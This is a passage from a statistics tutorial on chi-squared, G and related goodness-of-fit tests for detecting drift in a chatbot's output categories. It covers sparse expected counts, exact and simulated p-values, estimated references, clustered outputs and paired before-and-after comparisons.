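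The mean and variance of X² explain part of this. With k categories and no drift, the mean is exactly k − 1 for any sample size n. The count in a category with proportion p has mean np and variance np(1 − p), so the category's term in X² has a mean of 1 − p. These means add up to k − 1.

J. B. S. Haldane worked out the exact variance in 1937, and Taneichi, Sekiya and Imai (2003), in *Improvements of Goodness-of-Fit Statistics for Sparse Multinomials Based on Normalizing Transformations*, give it in a form equivalent to

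variance of X² = 2(k − 1) + (Σ1/p − k² − 2k + 2) ÷ n

where Σ1/p is the sum of 1 ÷ p over all the categories. The first part, 2(k − 1), is the variance of the chi-squared distribution. The rest is the error in that approximation, and it shrinks as n grows.

Each category adds 1/(np), the reciprocal of its expected count, to the variance. An expected count of 5 adds 0.2, an expected count of 1 adds 1, and an expected count of 0.02 adds 50.

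If the proportions are equal, Σ1/p is k², and the variance simplifies to 2(k − 1)(1 − 1/n). This is slightly less than the chi-squared variance, however small the expected counts are, which helps to explain why Koehler and Larntz could allow them to be as low as 0.25.

The formula also explains the order of their skewed cases. With many categories and an average expected count of 1, the statistic's variance is about 5.5 times that of the chi-squared distribution when one category holds 90% of the probability, about 1.5 times when two categories together hold half, and about 1.06 times when two together hold 10%.

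For the chatbot, the chi-squared variance is 8. The exact variance is 8.3 at 1,000 outputs, 8.6 at 500, 8.8 at 400 and 9.3 at 250. The approximation therefore gets worse only slowly from the strictest rule in the table to Minitab's. At 10 outputs, the exact variance is 40.

### Ten rare categories at once

Now suppose a company divides its model's outputs into four common categories, each with about a quarter of the total, and ten rare ones, each with a proportion of 1 in 10,000. The rare categories might be serious failures that testers hardly ever saw. The company labels 200 outputs. With 14 categories, the test has 13 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 22.4.

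Each rare category has an expected count of 0.02. If one output falls into one of them, that category contributes

(1 − 0.02)² ÷ 0.02 = 48

to X², more than twice the critical value. The alarm goes off no matter what the other 199 outputs are. The ten rare categories together have a proportion of 1 in 1,000, so the probability that at least one rare output turns up in an unchanged system is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18.1%. The actual false-alarm rate is therefore at least 18%, although the average expected count is above 14.

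The mean of X² is still 13. But Σ1/p is about 100,016, so the variance is

26 + (100,016 − 196 − 28 + 2) ÷ 200 = 525

which is twenty times the chi-squared value. The standard deviation is 23 instead of 5. The mean of 13 is also misleading, since X² is hardly ever near it. In about 82% of samples, no rare output appears and X² averages around 3. In the rest it is above 48.

Samples without a rare output are also a problem, because the four common categories must then produce an X² of about 22 to set off the alarm. Tested on their own, they would have three degrees of freedom and a critical value of 7.8. If a four-category test would detect a shift among them 80% of the time by the noncentral formula, the 14-category test would go off only about 28% of the time, and most of those alarms would come from rare outputs unrelated to the shift.

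The company could use simulation to find the critical value that gives a 5% false-alarm rate, which would be about 53, but the power against the same shift would then fall to about 17%. Gelman (2011), in *chi square fail when many cells have small expected values*, makes this point about sparse data in general. Simulation can always supply the right distribution for X², but the test is still "mostly noise" when many expected counts are near zero.

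But a large variance does not always cause many false alarms. Koehler and Larntz used one reference distribution with nearly equal proportions except for one extremely rare category. That category made the variance huge, but it appeared so rarely that the chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer, was quite adequate at the usual significance levels. At the 5% level, the false alarm rate depends on how often any rare output appears. With one rare category instead of ten, the company's 200 outputs would include a rare one only 2% of the time.

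### Appearances and disappearances

A rare output that appears can add a great deal to X², but one that fails to appear adds very little. If a category has an expected count of E and its observed count is zero, its term is

(0 − E)² ÷ E = E

If one output appears, the term is (1 − E)² ÷ E, which is close to 1 ÷ E when E is tiny. Koehler and Larntz calculated both for a range of expected counts, along with the probabilities of seeing zero or one output when nothing has changed.

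| Expected count | Added to X² if none appears | Added if one appears | Probability of none | Probability of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.00 | 3.20 | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 60.7% | 30.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 77.9% | 19.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 8.10 | 90.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 18.05 | 95.1% | 4.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 98.01 | 99.0% | 1.0% |

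With five categories and a critical value of 9.488, a single output can trigger the alarm by itself if its category's expected count is below about 0.09. A category's disappearance can do so only if its expected count is above about 9.5. The test can therefore fail to detect that a rare category has permanently disappeared, even though a single output in that category may be enough to cause a false alarm.

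In the example with ten rare categories, one output of a rare type is enough to set off the alarm at n = 200. If that type stopped occurring, its absence alone would not set off the alarm until the company had labelled about 224,000 outputs. No test could detect the disappearance from 200 outputs, because an unchanged system would produce none of that type in 98% of such samples.

The asymmetry remains at an expected count of 5. In the chatbot's sample of 1,000, a rise in crisis referrals to 12 would set off the alarm by itself, but the fall to zero described earlier would not. This is awkward for a company that worries more about losing crisis referrals than about having too many.

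A test that compares crisis referrals with everything else would do better, because its critical value is only 3.841. At 1,000 outputs, a count of zero gives an X² of 5.03, so the alarm would always go off if the model stopped producing referrals entirely. The actual false-alarm rate is 3.8%, slightly below Cochran's range even though the expected count meets the strictest rule. The alarm goes off at zero referrals or at ten or more, and most false alarms come from counts of ten or more.

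### How many outputs the rule requires

The "at least 5" rule translates directly into a sample size. The smallest expected count is n times the smallest proportion, so the rule requires

n ≥ 5 ÷ smallest reference proportion

For the chatbot this is 5 ÷ 0.005, or 1,000 outputs. If the company split crisis referrals into five equally common kinds, each would make up 0.1% of outputs and the rule would require 5,000 outputs. A category that makes up 0.01% of outputs would require 50,000.

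With five equally common categories, the rule would require only 25 outputs. That is probably stricter than necessary, since Koehler and Larntz found 10 to be enough. For skewed proportions, evidence from contingency tables and Minitab's simulations suggests that a team can often accept one or two expected counts somewhat below 5. But neither supports expected counts of 0.1 or 0.02, and the exact calculations above show how inaccurate the test can be with counts that small.

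The rule also doesn't indicate a test's power. The chatbot's full test meets the rule at 1,000 outputs, but by the noncentral formula, the company would need about 9,500 for an 80% chance of detecting a 50% drop in crisis referrals.

For other shifts, requiring an expected count of at least 5 in every category means labeling more outputs than the test needs. About 560 outputs give the chatbot's test 80% power against a doubling of policy refusals. At that sample size, only crisis referrals have an expected count below 5, at 2.8, which Cochran's rule allows. To raise that count to 5, a company would have to label another 440 outputs, unless it merged crisis referrals with another category or used an exact test.

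## Whether other tests rescue sparse categories

Sparse categories can make the p-value wrong, because X² does not follow the chi-squared distribution when expected counts are small. They can also leave the monitoring sample with too little information to distinguish drift from chance. Exact tests can correct the p-value, but they don't add information to the sample. StatsDirect's *Exact Tests on Counts*, a help page for a statistics package, recommends exact methods for small numbers but warns that they are "not a substitute for collecting larger samples".

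X² may also make poor use of the information in a sample. A reader of Gelman's blog asked whether Fisher's exact test had the same trouble with small counts, and Gelman replied that the issue was the choice of statistic, not whether the test was exact.

### Exact and simulated p-values

An exact multinomial test can use X² without the chi-squared distribution. Suppose the company labels only ten of the chatbot's outputs and finds eight full answers, one partial answer and one referral to crisis help. X² is 18.78, nearly all of it from the referral, and the chi-squared distribution gives a p-value of 0.0009. The exact p-value uses the list of all 1,001 possible sets of counts, as the exact false-alarm rate did earlier. Each set has this probability under the reference distribution:

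probability = n! × the product, over all categories, of (proportion^count ÷ count!)

The exact p-value is the total probability of all sets of counts whose X² is at least as large as the observed value. Here it is 0.060, so the sample does not set off an alarm at the 5% level.

The exact test raises an alarm when X² is 19 or more. Its actual false-alarm rate is 4.8%, compared with 11.7% for the chi-squared threshold. But it still uses only ten outputs, so if policy refusals doubled, it would raise an alarm in only 6.4% of samples. If the chatbot stopped making crisis referrals and gave full answers instead, the rate would be 1.1%. That is lower than if nothing had changed, because most of the test's alarms occur when a sample contains a crisis referral.

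A test is biased if some drift makes an alarm less likely than it would be without drift. Kim (2018), in *Multinomial Goodness-of-Fit Based on U-Statistics*, attributes much of this bias to the mean of X², which can fall when outputs move out of rare categories. If the chatbot's crisis referrals vanish, the mean stays below its usual value of 4 in any sample of fewer than 199 outputs. Kim's remedy is equivalent to subtracting from X² each category's observed count divided by its expected count. In a simulation with 800 outputs and 4,000 categories, the modified statistic had substantial power against a drift for which X² was badly biased. Kim notes that it can still be biased against other drifts.

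For larger samples, the company can estimate the p-value by simulation, which statisticians call the Monte Carlo method. Perkins, Tygert and Ward (2018), in *χ² and classical exact tests often wildly misreport significance*, describe a procedure that, with a known reference, comes down to three steps:

1. Draw n outputs at random from the reference distribution and count the categories.
2. Calculate X² for these simulated counts.
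3. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of simulated X² values that are at least as large as the observed one.

The standard error of the estimated p-value is √(P(1 − P) ÷ number of simulations), where P is the exact p-value. If P is 0.060, the standard error is 0.0024 with 10,000 simulations and 0.0001 with 4 million, which Perkins and colleagues ran for many of their examples. Simulation works for any statistic and any number of categories.

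Resin (2020), in *A Simple Algorithm for Exact Multinomial Tests*, found a faster way to do the exact calculation. The algorithm starts near the expected counts and works outwards, adding up the probabilities of sets of counts with a smaller X² than the observed one, until it finds no more. The p-value is one minus this total. With five categories, the amount of computation grows roughly with n² instead of n⁴. In a test on a million random reference distributions, each with a sample of 100 outputs in five categories, the algorithm took 0.6 milliseconds per sample on average, compared with 30 for listing every set and 53 for a Monte Carlo estimate with 10,000 simulations. However, the amount of computation rises exponentially with the number of categories.

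In the same million samples, the chi-squared approximation for X² at n = 100 was quite accurate in most cases, but it tended to make p-values below 0.1 too small. In one case with a category at 0.2%, the approximate p-value was 0.007 and the exact one 0.019.

*Zero-disparity Distribution Synthesis* can handle many more categories, but only if they all have equal proportions. X² then depends only on the sum of the squared counts. The algorithm counts how many ways each sum can arise for every sample size up to n, starting with one category and adding the others one at a time. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of categories. The paper mentions an extension to unequal proportions but does not develop it, so the published method would not work for a chatbot that gives full answers 90% of the time.

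Its results also show that the chi-squared approximation can fail at strict significance levels even when every expected count is above 5. A procedure from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for checking random number generators sorts at least 55 p-values into ten equal categories and uses a significance level of 0.0001. With 55 p-values, each expected count is 5.5, but using the approximation raises the false-alarm rate from about 0.000098 to 0.000159. This matters to a company that runs many tests and sets a strict level for each.

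An exact test is a sensible default for small samples. *Small numbers in chi-square and G–tests*, in the Handbook of Biological Statistics, recommends one whenever the total sample size is below 1,000. In its example of 11 knee injuries, nine on the right and two on the left, the chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.035 and the exact test gives 0.065.

### Merging rare categories

The traditional remedy is to merge rare categories until the expected counts are large enough. At n = 100, the chatbot's expected counts are 90, 6, 2.5, 1 and 0.5. Merging the three smallest gives 4, which breaks the "at least 5" rule, so they must also be merged with either the full or the partial answers, leaving two categories. The obvious choice is full answers against everything else, with expected counts of 90 and 10. Keeping three categories (full answers, partial answers and the rest) would take 125 outputs.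 Minitab's looser rule allows four categories at n = 100, but only if the company merges inability refusals with crisis referrals, which have little in common.

Suppose the 100 outputs contain 90 full answers, 6 partial answers and 4 refusals citing inability, with no policy refusals and no crisis referrals. X² is 12.0 with five categories but zero when everything except full answers is merged into one category, because 90 and 10 are exactly the expected counts. The chatbot may have started to claim inability where it used to cite a policy, but the merged test cannot detect that change, even if the company labels more outputs.

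Merging categories also makes the test less sensitive to a simple increase in one of them. By the noncentral chi-squared formula, detecting a doubling of policy refusals with 80% power takes 465 outputs with five categories, about 590 with three and about 1,130 with two. The two-category test needs the most outputs because the extra policy refusals are a small addition to a group that already makes up 10% of outputs.

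The Handbook of Biological Statistics argues that merging rare categories increases power, because rare categories add degrees of freedom but little to X². That is reasonable for its example, which compares ankle injuries in basketball and volleyball players and takes the expected counts from the data. When the reference distribution is known in advance, a single rare output can contribute most of X², so merging may remove mostly noise or mostly signal.

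Merging helps when the rare categories are likely to rise together. In the earlier example with ten rare failures, each making up 1 in 10,000 outputs, Pearson's test on 200 outputs gave false alarms at least 18% of the time. If the company merges the ten into one category and sets the alarm to go off at two or more rare outputs of any kind, the false-alarm rate is 1.7%. If all ten failures became ten times as common, this test would detect the increase 60% of the time.

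The rule against choosing categories after seeing the monitoring sample also applies to merges. At n = 100, there are eight ways to merge the chatbot's five categories into two groups that meet the expected-count rule. Suppose the counts are 85, 10, 2, 3 and 0. Comparing full answers with everything else gives an X² of 2.78, below the critical value of 3.841. But if somebody notices the extra partial answers and inability refusals and compares those two together with everything else, X² is 5.53 and the alarm goes off. They could easily find a plausible reason for the grouping afterwards. Perkins and colleagues call merging "a black art" that can improperly influence the result.

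### The G-test and its relatives

The best-known alternative to X² is the G-test, which compares the probability of the observed counts under the reference with their probability under the proportions that fit them best:

G = 2 × the sum, over all categories, of observed count × ln(observed count ÷ expected count)

An empty category contributes zero to the sum that defines the G statistic. G has the same large-sample distribution as X², so the usual critical values apply when expected counts are large.

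Noel Cressie and Timothy Read put both statistics into one family in 1984, the power-divergence family:

2 ÷ (c(c + 1)) × the sum, over all categories, of observed × ((observed ÷ expected)^c − 1)

Setting c to 1 gives X², and letting c approach 0 gives G. Cressie and Read recommended c = 2/3 as a compromise. For the month in the running example, with 1,000 outputs, X² is 10.38 (p = 0.035), the compromise statistic is 9.96 (p = 0.041) and G is 9.21 (p = 0.056), so the G-test would not have raised the alarm.

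G and X² differ most when a category is rare. Because the observed and expected counts have the same total, each category's contribution to G can be written as 2 × (observed × ln(observed ÷ expected) − observed + expected). This is never negative, so it is easy to compare with the category's term in X².

| Expected count | X² if none appears | G if none appears | X² if one appears | G if one appears |
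|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 3.20 | 4.78 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8.10 | 2.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 98.01 | 7.23 |

When a category disappears from the outputs, it adds twice as much to G as to Pearson's X², but a single output in a very rare category adds far less to G than to X². With five categories, one output can set off the G-test by itself only if its category's expected count is below about 0.003, compared with 0.09 for Pearson's test. At n = 1,000, the G-test is certain to go off if the chatbot stops making crisis referrals, because their absence alone adds 10 to G. Pearson's test would go off only about 22% of the time.

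The G-test can still have the wrong false-alarm rate. *Goodness of fit statistics for sparse contingency tables* also simulated it with 100 categories, 20 to 90 of which had an expected count of 0.08. Among samples with the most common number of empty categories, the G-test at the 5% level gave false alarms at most 1.0% of the time, and the test with c = 2/3 at most 1.7%. A threshold that strict reduces power, and the remedy is again to simulate the threshold.

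Once each test has a correct threshold, the better one depends on the drift. Earlier studies, which Resin summarises, mostly used references with equal proportions. For those references, X² has more power if the drift concentrates outputs in a few categories, and G has more if it spreads them over many. Resin also compared the tests on 50 outputs with a skewed reference of 10%, 70% and 20%, and found that X² was the most biased and G had no visible bias. This example is small, but the chatbot's reference is even more skewed.

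### Statistics that give rare categories less weight

Perkins and colleagues recommend dropping Pearson's division by the expected count. Their root-mean-square statistic is the square root of the average squared difference between the observed and reference proportions. Without the division, the threshold depends on the reference distribution. That would have been a serious obstacle in 1900, but a computer can now find each threshold by simulation.

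In one experiment, Perkins and colleagues gave two categories 25% of the outputs each and split the remaining half equally among the others. The drift changed the first two shares to 37.5% and 12.5% and left the rest alone. They simulated 40,000 samples of 200 outputs and tested them at the 1% level. The root-mean-square statistic detected the drift in at least 99% of samples. X² detected it in fewer than 80% with 16 categories and fewer than 5% with 256 or more. With 16 categories, the smallest expected count is about 7, so checking the "at least 5" rule would not have revealed the problem.

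The root-mean-square statistic needed about 185 outputs to detect this drift 99% of the time, regardless of the number of categories. X² needed 90% more with 16 categories and over 300% more with 128 or more, because it picks up more noise from the categories that have not changed. The chi-squared approximation does not explain the difference, since all the p-values came from simulation.

This experiment suits the root-mean-square statistic, because the drift is in the two most common categories. The statistic can do worse when the change is in less common ones, as another of their examples shows. They used data from a survey of self-rated health in 335 matched pairs of Asian Americans, one born in the US and one abroad, and tested whether the table of answers was symmetric. They then altered the counts to make it asymmetric. When they changed two common cells from 43 and 43 to 56 and 30,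 the p-value was 0.014 for the root-mean-square statistic and 0.109 for X². When they changed two less common cells from 11 and 8 to 19 and 0, the p-value was 0.131 for the root-mean-square statistic, 0.0015 for X² and 0.00016 for G.

For the chatbot, this weakness would be serious. In the month's sample, the shortfall of 26 full answers makes up 73% of the sum of squared differences between observed and expected counts, though it contributes only 7% of X². If crisis referrals stopped, the average sum of squared differences at n = 1,000 would rise from about 186 to 227. Its standard deviation without drift is about 195, so the test would hardly ever detect the change. Perkins and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend using G as well when rare categories matter.

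Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing For Densities and High-Dimensional Multinomials*, keep the division but limit it. With k categories, their truncated chi-squared statistic is

the sum, over all categories, of ((observed − expected)² − observed) ÷ (the larger of the reference proportion and 1/k)

The limit stops a tiny reference proportion from inflating the statistic. It works well with hundreds of categories, but the chatbot has only five, so the smallest allowed divisor is 20%. Crisis referrals would then have the same divisor as partial answers. Relative to full answers, a given difference in the number of crisis referrals would have one fortieth of the weight it has in X².

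Balakrishnan and Wasserman simulated samples of 200 outputs in 2,000 categories and also set the thresholds by simulation. When all categories were equally common, X², G and the truncated statistic performed about equally well. When each category's proportion was instead inversely proportional to its frequency rank, the results depended on the drift. X² and G could fail dramatically if it mainly affected the two most common categories, and the truncated statistic did worse than the others if it moved every category slightly up or down.

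*Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, a review article by Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), adds the sum of squared differences to the comparison, which is equivalent to the root-mean-square statistic. With 400 outputs in 1,000 categories, this statistic had high power when the drift was in the most common categories and low power when the drift was spread over all of them, consistent with what Perkins and colleagues found.

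| Statistic | Drift it tends to miss |
|---|---|
| X² | Changes in common categories when there are many rare ones; disappearance of a rare category |
| G | Changes in common categories when there are many rare ones |
| Root-mean-square | Changes in rare categories |
| Truncated chi-squared | Changes in categories far rarer than 1/k; small changes spread over many unequal categories |

### How the sample grows with the number of categories

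No statistic is best against every drift, so theorists often compare tests by their worst case. They fix the false-alarm rate and a minimum drift size, then find which drift of at least that size each test is most likely to miss. The minimax test has the lowest chance of missing its worst-case drift. The size of a drift, ε, is the sum of the absolute changes in all the proportions. If policy refusals rise by 2.5 percentage points and full answers fall by 2.5, ε is 0.05.

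Balakrishnan and Wasserman report that, for the hardest reference distributions, the smallest drift that the best test can reliably detect is proportional to k^(1/4) ÷ √n. Solving for the sample size gives

n proportional to √k ÷ ε²

With 100 times as many categories, the company needs only about ten times as many outputs to detect a drift of the same size, even if most categories never appear in the sample. Estimating all the proportions to the same accuracy would take about 100 times as many. Halving ε quadruples the required sample size in both cases. The theory leaves out the constant of proportionality, so the company can't use it alone to calculate the sample size for the chatbot.

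The truncated statistic achieves this rate, but X² and G do not in general. References with nearly equal proportions need the largest samples. If nearly all outputs fall into a few categories, a much smaller sample may be enough, because the test behaves as though only those categories existed. Gregory and Paul Valiant designed a test that adapts to the reference. It combines a reweighted version of X² for the more common categories with a single count that merges the rarest ones. The test performed well in most of Balakrishnan and Wasserman's simulations. However, the user has to choose where the rare categories begin, and the choice recommended by theory depends on the size of the drift, which is unknown.

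The minimax guarantee is little help to a company worried about losing crisis referrals. Losing all of them gives an ε of only 0.01, the same as if partial answers rose from 6% to 6.5% and full answers fell by the same amount. A test designed for the worst drift of a given ε isn't designed to give the loss of crisis referrals more weight.

### Separate tests for rare categories that matter

If a rare category matters, the company can compare it with all the others combined, as in the focused test for policy refusals. With only two categories, the exact test is a binomial test, which uses the probability of each possible count of, say, crisis referrals if every output has the same chance of being one. A one-sided version can test only for a decrease in crisis referrals.

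The chance that an unchanged chatbot makes no crisis referrals in n outputs is 0.995ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 598 outputs. With at least that many outputs, a one-sided test at the 5% level goes off whenever there are no crisis referrals, so it is certain to detect a complete stop. No test with a 5% false-alarm rate could guarantee this with fewer outputs, because it would have to go off for every sample without a crisis referral, and an unchanged chatbot would produce such samples more than 5% of the time.

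If the company runs several such tests, each needs a stricter significance level. The Handbook of Biological Statistics recommends the Bonferroni correction, which divides the overall level by the number of tests. If the company runs the full five-category test, a test for a fall in crisis referrals and a test for a rise in inability refusals, each has a level of 1.67%. The chance of at least one false alarm is then at most 5%, provided each test's false-alarm rate doesn't exceed its level.

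| Test | Outputs needed for a certain alarm if crisis referrals stop |
|---|---|
| X², five categories, 5% level | 1,898 |
| G, five categories, 5% level | 949 |
| Exact binomial, one of three tests, 1.67% level | 817 |
| Exact binomial, only test, 5% level | 598 |

At n = 1,000, the corrected test for inability refusals goes off at a count of 18 or more, where 10 are expected, and has about 70% power if their true proportion doubles. If crisis referrals halve, their corrected test goes off only 8% of the time, because it requires a count of zero. The correction also raises the full test's critical value from 9.488 to about 12.1, so the month's X² of 10.38 would no longer set off the alarm. The company should therefore reserve separate tests for the few categories where a change would require action.

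Ten types of rare failure, each occurring in 1 in 10,000 outputs, can be tested separately at the 0.5% level. In a sample of 200, a test raises an alarm only if its type of failure appears at least twice. The combined false-alarm rate is about 0.2%, far below the 18% of Pearson's test. But if one type became ten times as common, its test would raise an alarm only 1.7% of the time. To be certain of detecting that one type had stopped, the company would need about 53,000 outputs. It could reach that number by combining several months, but checking repeatedly as the sample grows adds false alarms.

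## When the reference is estimated, outputs are related or labels are wrong

The calculations so far assume that the company knows the reference proportions exactly, that the outputs are independent and that every label is right. If any of these assumptions fails, the false-alarm rate can be far from 5%, no matter how large the expected counts are.

### A reference with its own sampling error

Let N be the number of test outputs used to estimate the reference proportions. If N was 1,000, the company counted 25 policy refusals, and a second batch from the same chatbot could easily have had 20 or 30. The one-sample test doesn't account for this uncertainty, so any error in the reference counts as drift.

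When nothing has changed, the difference between a category's share in the monitoring sample and its share in the reference sample has variance

p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/N)

where p is the category's true proportion. The chi-squared distribution allows only for p(1 − p)/n, so X² is too large by a factor of about 1 + n/N. The actual false-alarm rate with five categories is the probability that a chi-squared variable with four degrees of freedom exceeds 9.488 divided by this factor.

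| Size of the reference sample | Factor | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of n | 3 | 53% |
| Equal to n | 2 | 31% |
| 2 × n | 1.5 | 18% |
| 5 × n | 1.2 | 9.5% |
| 10 × n | 1.1 | 7.1% |
| 100 × n | 1.01 | 5.2% |

Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, confirmed the 31% false-alarm rate by simulating 10,000 pairs of samples with five categories. The simulation used the population stability index, a drift measure that behaves like X² when two distributions are close. With 1,000 outputs in each sample, the one-sample formula gave false alarms 31.6% of the time and the two-sample formula 5.0%. When one sample was twice the size of the other, the one-sample formula gave 18.3%. Ba lists that figure for both cases, but it fits only when the reference sample is larger. When the monitoring sample is larger, the rate should be about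 53%.

These rates are averages over all the references the company might have drawn, but it draws one and uses it every month, so the error doesn't cancel out. If the true rate of policy refusals is 2.5% but the test batch happened to contain only 16 in 1,000, an unchanged chatbot will set off the alarm in about 40% of months.

A two-sample test corrects for this. It estimates each category's proportion from both samples together:

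pooled share = (reference count + monitoring count) ÷ (N + n)

A category's expected count is its pooled share times N in the reference sample and times n in the monitoring sample. X² is again the sum of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected, now over every category in both samples, which makes ten terms for the chatbot. The test still has four degrees of freedom and a critical value of 9.488. This is the ordinary test for a contingency table with two rows, so the exact calculations on Cochran's rule apply to it directly.

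*Two-Sample Test for Sparse High Dimensional Multinomial Distributions* (Plunkett and Park, 2017) gives the same statistic, but its printed formula leaves out every term with an observed count of zero. If the two samples are the same size, this loses half of the evidence that crisis referrals have stopped. A company should leave out a category only if it is empty in both samples.

For the month in the running example, the one-sample X² was 10.38. The two-sample X² is 4.32 (p = 0.36) if the reference proportions came from 1,000 outputs, and 9.09 (p = 0.059) if they came from 10,000. With that month's counts, the two-sample test sets off the alarm only if the reference sample had more than about 15,000 outputs.

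An estimated reference also reduces power. In the noncentral formula, n × N ÷ (n + N) replaces n. With an exact reference, the company needs 465 monitoring outputs to detect a doubling of policy refusals with 80% power. With an estimated reference, it needs about 488 if N is 10,000 and about 870 if N is 1,000. If N is 465 or less, no monitoring sample is large enough. Ba derives a similar limit for other measures of drift and concludes that the company must then enlarge the reference sample.

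### A category that the reference never contained

If the test batch had no outputs in some category, such as replies in the wrong language, that category's expected count is zero, and a single such output after release makes the one-sample X² infinite. Replacing the zero with a tiny invented proportion doesn't help, because the output then adds roughly one divided by the invented expected count, which is large when that count is small.

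A category that never appears in the reference can still have a true proportion above zero. The upper 95% confidence limit on that proportion is about 3 ÷ N, where N is the number of reference outputs (the "rule of three"). If a chatbot gave no wrong-language replies in 1,000 reference outputs, the limit is 0.3%, so it could give three in a monitoring sample of 1,000 without having changed.

The two-sample statistic stays finite, but it can still give false alarms. If the reference has no outputs of the new type, each one in the monitoring sample adds N ÷ n to X². With 10,000 reference outputs and 1,000 monitoring outputs, a single one adds 10. The critical value for six categories is 11.070, so ordinary variation in the other five takes X² past it about 90% of the time. If only one of the 11,000 outputs is of the new type, it has a 9% chance of falling in the monitoring sample even without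 drift. In the two-sample G-test, that output would add only 4.8.

An exact calculation is easy in this case. If nothing has changed, the probability that all x outputs of the new type fall in the monitoring sample is about (n ÷ (n + N))^x. With equal samples, it takes five such outputs to bring this probability below 5%. With a reference ten times as large, two are enough to bring it down to 0.8%. The company should include an "anything else" category before release, so that reviewers don't have to invent one later.

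### Several outputs from one conversation

Outputs from the same conversation, such as repeated refusals to a persistent user, are often related. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar they are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than outputs from different conversations and 1 if they always fall in the same category. If each conversation contributes m outputs, the variance of a category's share is larger than for independent outputs by a factor called the design effect:

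design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The 1 comes from each output's own variance, and the rest from its correlation with the other m − 1 outputs in the conversation. *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations*, a paper on clinical trials, credits the idea to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Researchers use the same formula to calculate how many patients they need in trials that assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment.

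With five outputs per conversation and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the design effect is 2.2, so a sample of 1,000 outputs is as precise as about 455 independent ones. Without drift, X² averages 2.2 times what it would if the outputs were independent, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 37%. Sampling more conversations of the same size doesn't lower this rate.

Real model outputs can be even more strongly related. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four AI models with web search 120 questions, five times each, and recorded whether each answer named a person. The questions asked for the best estate agent, car dealer or insurance broker in a city. The 20 answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90. The 2,400 answers therefore held about as much information as 407 independent ones. A five-category test with that design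 effect would give false alarms about 81% of the time.

In one comparison, the models named somebody in 66 of 180 answers to English questions and in 28 of 180 answers to the same questions in the local language. A test that treated the answers as independent gave a p-value of 0.0000073. Żatuchin's correction for the design effect raised it to 0.074.

J. N. K. Rao and Alastair Scott published the usual correction for X² in 1981. *Hypotheses Testing from Complex Survey Data Using Bootstrap Weights* (2019) gives the simpler of their two versions, which divides X² by an average design effect and keeps the usual critical value. With k categories, the average is

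the sum, over all categories, of (observed share ÷ reference share) × (1 − observed share) × the category's design effect, divided by k − 1

For the chatbot without drift, the weight is 0.1 for full answers and between 0.94 and 0.995 for each of the other four categories. The company therefore needs good estimates of how strongly refusals, partial answers and crisis referrals cluster, while the clustering of full answers has little effect on the weighted average. If that average is 2.2, the month's X² falls from 10.38 to 4.72, and the p-value rises to 0.32.

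The simpler version works best when the design effects are similar across categories. In a simulation in *Hypotheses Testing from Complex Survey Data*, some members of the population were more likely to enter the sample than others. At a nominal level of 5%, Pearson's test of independence gave false alarms 11% of the time and the Rao–Scott version 2% of the time. The bootstrap test that the paper proposes gave them 5% of the time. In samples of 500, it detected a weak association 38% of the time, compared with 23% for the Rao–Scott version.

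To apply the bootstrap to the chatbot, the company would draw conversations at random from its monitoring sample, with replacement, until the new sample was as large as the original. It would then calculate X² for the new sample, using the original sample's proportions as the reference. Repeating this thousands of times gives the distribution X² would have without drift. The company must keep each conversation whole, because Żatuchin found that drawing individual answers instead of whole questions made confidence intervals about a third too narrow.

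A design effect from one set of outputs may not apply to another. In Żatuchin's data it ranged from 2.3 for questions about Poland to 8.9 for questions about the Baltic countries. The company should also estimate the design effect separately before and after release. If it pools the two periods, real drift between them looks like clustering, and the correction hides some of that drift.

If the company has plenty of conversations, it can avoid the problem by labelling one randomly chosen output from each. Labelling 1,000 outputs from 1,000 conversations costs the same as labelling five from each of 200, and it gives 2.2 times as much information when the correlation between outputs from the same conversation is 0.3. The reference sample must follow the same rule, because choosing one output per conversation gives long conversations less weight. If some users start many conversations, the company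 should choose one output per user instead.

### The same prompts every month

Many companies also keep a fixed set of test prompts and ask them again each month. This usually makes the test too quiet.

Suppose the chatbot gets the same 1,000 prompts each month and the company knows the chatbot's long-run output proportions on them. The chatbot nearly always refuses some prompts and never refuses others. Such differences between prompts make up a share ρ of the variance that the chi-squared distribution allows for, but they are the same every month, so they add nothing to the month-to-month variation. The design effect therefore falls to 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 0.7 and the actual false-alarm rate is only 0.9%.

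If the company divides X² by 0.7, the false-alarm rate returns to 5%. The company then needs about 326 outputs instead of 465 to detect a doubling of policy refusals, according to the noncentral formula.

Navarro and Foxcroft's statistics textbook describes an extreme case in which fifty people each choose four cards and everyone picks one of each suit. The choices are very far from random, but each suit is chosen exactly 50 times, so X² is zero. *Hypotheses Testing from Complex Survey Data* found a milder version in a simulation where the sample contained a fixed number from each of ten groups. Tests that ignored the grouping gave false alarms only 1% to 2% of the time. With the smaller samples, one of these tests detected a real effect 12% of the time, compared with 30% for the bootstrap version.

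When the company compares answers from before and after an update, it can pair them by prompt. For a single category, McNemar's test counts only the prompts whose answers changed. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 prompts switched to a policy refusal after the update and 12 switched away from one. The statistic is

(30 − 12)² ÷ (30 + 12) = 7.71

on one degree of freedom, with a p-value of 0.005. If the chatbot refused 25 of the prompts before the update, it refused 43 afterwards. A two-sample test on those totals gives an X² of only 4.93 and a p-value of 0.026.

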